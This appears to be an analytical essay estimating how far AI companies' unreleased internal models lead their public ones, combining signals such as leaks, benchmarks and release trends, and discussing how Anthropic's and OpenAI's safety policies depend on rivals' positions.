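The unseen margin varies widely across the remaining range of speed-ups. If a company keeps each model internal for three months and its old rate of progress was 1 index point a month, its average margin is 3.9 points with a speed-up of 1.3, 6 points with a speed-up of 2 and 9 points with a speed-up of 3. None of these speed-ups would have surprised METR after its eleven weeks with Anthropic's data.

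## Combining the signals: how large the gap is and how uncertain

Few people have put a number on how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and their numbers measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Buck's guess, 2026 | How much sooner an employee learns things than a well-connected outsider | 2.5 months |
| Common rule of thumb | How far internal models are ahead of released ones | About 6 months |
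| scaling01 on Mythos Preview, early 2026 | Lead over Anthropic's best public model | 6 ECI points (3 to 11), or about 5 months of progress |
| Anthropic's scores for Model 2, July 2026 | Lead over Mythos 5 | 1.5 points on Anthropic's own index, or about 1 month |

Buck's figure is about knowledge, so it can't be used as an estimate of a capability gap. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders write that the figure is close to the median view of the company staff Buck asked, though they would like someone to run a proper survey.

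Buck and Anders put the figure so low mainly because they think the companies have few important secrets. Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. They also guess that taking a technical job at one of the companies would close more than half, but not all, of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. They acknowledge that open-weight models probably owe a lot to distillation, so the developers of those models may be further behind in methods than the scores suggest.

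Replies to Buck and Anders argue that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and that someone who could see 2.5 months ahead would miss most of that work. One reply also suggests that secrets spread between the leading companies more easily than they reach the public. If so, a rival's information gap is smaller than an outside analyst's.

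Buck and Anders warn that the advantage could grow well beyond 2.5 months if AI starts to speed up research dramatically, because gossip might dwindle as releases slow down.

The six-month rule has less evidence behind it. People repeat it online without data, and it fits poorly with how engineers would behave. If OpenAI's staff had a coding tool six months better than anything on sale, they would have little use for Anthropic's public one, and using it might give a competitor information about their work. But an internal model can be several months ahead in one field, such as mathematics, and still be too slow or unfinished for daily use. Six months is also much longer than the three and a half months the public waited for a model of Mythos Preview's class.

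Measurement error alone can be larger than Buck's whole estimate. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks, about four months less than on private ones. The results differ this much even though every model compared was available for testing.

### What each signal is good for

The signals in this table run roughly from the most to the least useful for estimating a hidden model's ability:

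| Signal | Tells most about | Lead time | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-access assessment | Ability and rate of progress | Weeks to months, or longer if the model never goes on sale | The rate may be a third lower or half as high again |
| Preannounced result | Ability in one field | One to eight months | Overstates the later product or the general lead |
| Release trend | General ability | Depends on the assumed lag | About 5 points either way, and more when the trend bends |
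| Anonymous test | Existence and rough ability | 5 days to 2 weeks | Wrong owner, or a lucky score |
| Leaked name | Existence and launch date | 1 to 4 weeks | Wrong version number or price, or a forgery |
| Staff remarks | Existence of something better | Days to months | Too vague to convert into points |
| Chips and spending | Upper limit on training | A year or more | About 20-fold, depending on how the company divides its chips |

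A leaked name ranks low here, but it is among the best signs of when a launch will close the gap. To estimate how good a company's best model is, an analyst can start from the release trend, adjust it for results announced before release and insiders' assessments, and use the hardware only to rule out impossible values.

### Counting each fact once

Suppose the release trend puts a company's best internal model at 174 points, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 4. Early benchmark results suggest 180, with a typical error of 6. All these numbers are invented. The best combination gives more weight to the more precise estimate:

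combined estimate = *w* × 174 + (1 − *w*) × 180

*w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ is 4 and σ₂ is 6. The correlation ρ is 0 if the two errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

If the errors are unrelated, *w* is 0.69, the combined estimate is 176 and its typical error falls from 4 to 3.3. But both estimates may depend on the same benchmarks, which the company may have trained its models to do well on. If that makes the correlation between the errors 0.5, *w* rises to 0.86, the estimate is 175 and its typical error is 3.9. The early results then add almost nothing, and at a correlation of two-thirds they add nothing.

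Nobody knows these correlations exactly, but an analyst can group claims by their original source, as with copied leaks. For example, the leaked draft about Mythos Preview, the model's system card and scaling01's estimate all depend on what Anthropic measured or wrote, so they are not three independent sources. Mills's sources and Kaplan's charts may also be evidence of the same few internal models at Anthropic.

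A new forecast can look like new evidence even when it relies on findings an analyst has already counted. In November 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project moved its dates for advanced AI much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single reason. An analyst who has already used METR's findings should therefore not raise an estimate again in response to this forecast.

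Their update uses several methods to forecast when AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers, and most of the resulting dates fall in 2027. These methods are not independent either. One keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's findings about Anthropic, and another extends Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research it has automated. If Anthropic's measurements are unrepresentative, both dates are wrong for the same reason.

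### The likely size of the margin

A company's average unseen margin is its internal lag multiplied by its rate of progress. The documented cases are consistent with a lag of about 3 months for models that companies mean to sell, though a typical error of 2 months is not too wide. A rate of 1.5 points a month is between the public trend and the faster estimates for Anthropic. If the typical error in that rate is 0.45 points a month, the average margin is 4.5 points, with a typical error of 3.4 points. A margin of 4.5 points is a little over half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

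Most of the uncertainty comes from the lag. Knowing the rate of progress exactly would reduce the typical error only from 3.4 points to 3, while knowing the lag exactly would reduce it to 1.4. Finding out when staff first used a model would therefore improve the estimate more than measuring the trend more precisely.

On any given day the margin may be between zero and about 10 points. At this rate, the six-month rule implies a margin of 9 points, which is possible but too high as an average.

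Anthropic's past lags no longer predict when customers will get its next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If Anthropic keeps improving its internal models by 2 points a month, each month of the pause adds 2 points to its margin.

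A pause in training, by contrast, slows development of the internal models themselves, so the margin is less likely to grow. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that in August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. An analyst who knows only that a company has "paused" can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

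### Which company is ahead

Rivals often care more about their position relative to each other than about the margin. Suppose company A's public models are 2 months ahead of company B's, and an analyst expects each company's internal lag to be 3 months, with a standard deviation of 2. Then:

A's internal lead = public lead + A's lag − B's lag

The expected lead is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 months, the same as in public. If the two errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the standard deviation of the lead is:

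√(2² + 2²) = 2.83 months

B is ahead internally if the true lead is below zero. Zero is 2 / 2.83 = 0.71 standard deviations below the expected lead, so the chance that B is ahead is 24%. With a standard deviation of 4 months for each lag, the chance rises to 36%.

The errors may not be independent. If competition is forcing every company to release sooner, the analyst has overestimated both lags, and the two mistakes largely cancel. The errors can also go in opposite directions, for example if B holds its model back for safety reasons while A hurries to use the opportunity. The chance that B is ahead is then:

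| Relationship between the errors | Standard deviation of 2 months | Standard deviation of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions (correlation −0.5) | 28% | 39% |
| Independent | 24% | 36% |
| Same direction (correlation 0.5) | 16% | 31% |
| Strongly in the same direction (correlation 0.8) | 6% | 21% |

The normal distribution is a rough fit because it allows negative lags. With a mean of 3 months and a standard deviation of 4, it gives a 23% chance that customers get a model before the staff do. An exponential distribution rules out negative lags and has many short lags and a few very long ones. With a mean and standard deviation of 3 months, it gives B a 26% chance of being ahead, compared with 32% for a normal distribution with the same spread. So the 36% in the table is probably a little high.

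A mistake about one company's average lag can matter more than any of this. If B's expected lag is 5 months instead of 3, the expected lead is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0, and the chance that B is ahead is 50% however wide the errors are. This could easily happen when one company pauses its releases, which makes its rival look further ahead in public even though the internal order hasn't changed.

A's own managers know more than the analyst because they know A's lag. If that lag is exactly 3 months, only the uncertainty about B remains, and the chance that B is ahead falls from 24% to 16%. But most companies have more than one rival. If A has four, each 2 months behind in public and with independent lags, the chance that A is ahead of all of them is 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

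### Informed observers who were wrong

People with excellent access have both overestimated and underestimated competitors. OpenAI apparently underestimated its lead on the most important advance of the period because it wrongly assumed that rivals already knew its method for training reasoning models. Its researchers had more reason than anyone to ask whether rivals had the method, but knowing how well it worked did little to help them judge who else had found it.

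People made the opposite mistake with DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model released in December 2024. According to Buck and Anders, it was much better than most people seem to have expected, including employees of American AI companies. Those employees had internal models for comparison and friends at other American companies, but neither would have helped much in judging a Chinese developer.

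Publication dates can mislead too. In 2022 Google's DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more training text. Buck and Anders write that people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew these laws, so it would have been a mistake to infer from the paper that DeepMind was ahead of either company in this area.

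The AI Futures Project's error is the easiest to measure, because the group had published its probabilities beforehand. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They tried three kinds of evidence: the length of tasks that models can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters called somewhat encouraging, though they stressed that they were still very uncertain.

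In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4%. The agreement among the three methods in August did little to rule out a large forecasting error, because each method was a different way of setting the same quantity in one larger model, and an error elsewhere in that model would have affected all three.

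The evidence about programmers shows how much room there was for disagreement. Kokotajlo's central estimate was that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. METR had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. The group's simplest formula assumes that the speed-up minus one keeps doubling until the speed-up reaches 20. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, the wait is:

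5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

The Anthropic survey, after a correction for Mythos Preview being unusually good, suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months. Starting from a speed-up of 4, the same formula gives a wait of 9 months. Kokotajlo had good reason to discount the survey, because employees probably overestimate how much their own tools help them. But choosing between outside measurements and employees' reports changes the estimated wait by a year.

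A 4% event should happen once in 25 times, and the figure of 1.7 is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3, in which case the August model would have done much better. The group still treated its model as wrong and listed possible reasons, but didn't firmly conclude which one was responsible.

These mistakes go in both directions, so it is better for an analyst to widen the range than to always add a few months to a rival's position. In the two-company example, the column with a standard deviation of 4 months probably deserves more weight than the one with 2, at least for a rival that publishes little.

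### Plans that depend on being ahead

Some companies' safety plans depend on their position relative to rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as adopting responsible practices that competitors then copy, partly because they want to hire the same people. Amodei thinks this works better for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

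A company that wants to use part of its lead for safety work needs to know how large the lead is. In the example, A's managers estimate a 16% chance that B is already ahead. If A stops work and B doesn't, that chance rises to 31% after one month and 50% after two. A company that greatly underestimates its lead, as OpenAI apparently did with reasoning models, may rush when it has time to be careful.

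Anthropic has written this dependence on rivals into its safety rules. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out three cases:

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
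| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it meets the company's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Anthropic told investors it might imminently reach that threshold. Whether it has to delay under the appendix may therefore soon depend mainly on what it believes about its rivals.

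Public signals will almost never meet the standard for the leading case, which requires Anthropic to have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". If "soon" means within three months, "clear" means 95% certain, and a rival's lag has a standard deviation of 2 months, a company that knows its own lag is average would need a public lead of 6.3 months over that rival. Epoch AI found that even the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones on average, and Anthropic and OpenAI released their newest flagships eight days apart in November.

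Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these cases applies and will have to use its best judgement, so its promise to delay is weakest when rivals are most secretive. However, it reserves the right to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so. Its current halt to general releases shows that it will hold models back even in a close race. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, though that part may not have been the appendix on competitors.

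Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It changed this promise because it feared that if only the careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from within Anthropic, the change was less abrupt than it sounds because the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

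OpenAI's rule works in the opposite direction, because a rival's progress can lead it to relax its safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another company builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and protects it less well than OpenAI has promised to protect its own. To do so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

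The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would include a rival's unreleased model, but OpenAI would struggle to confirm anything about one. When its safety advisers judge the risk that already exists, they look at other companies' *deployed* models and at public evidence of their safeguards. The summary in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions only a developer that "releases" a high-risk system. A rumour about a competitor's internal model should therefore not be enough to loosen OpenAI's rules, which is sensible because such rumours are often wrong.

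This clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the "critical" levels that the framework had treated as hypothetical. OpenAI still judged Astra under the existing framework on 1 September. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new training practices as still in progress.

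Both companies could apply their clauses more easily if someone could compare their internal models without passing on trade secrets. Amodei wants every leading company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If the same evaluators worked inside several companies, they could give Anthropic a simple yes or no on whether any competitor was close to a highly capable model.
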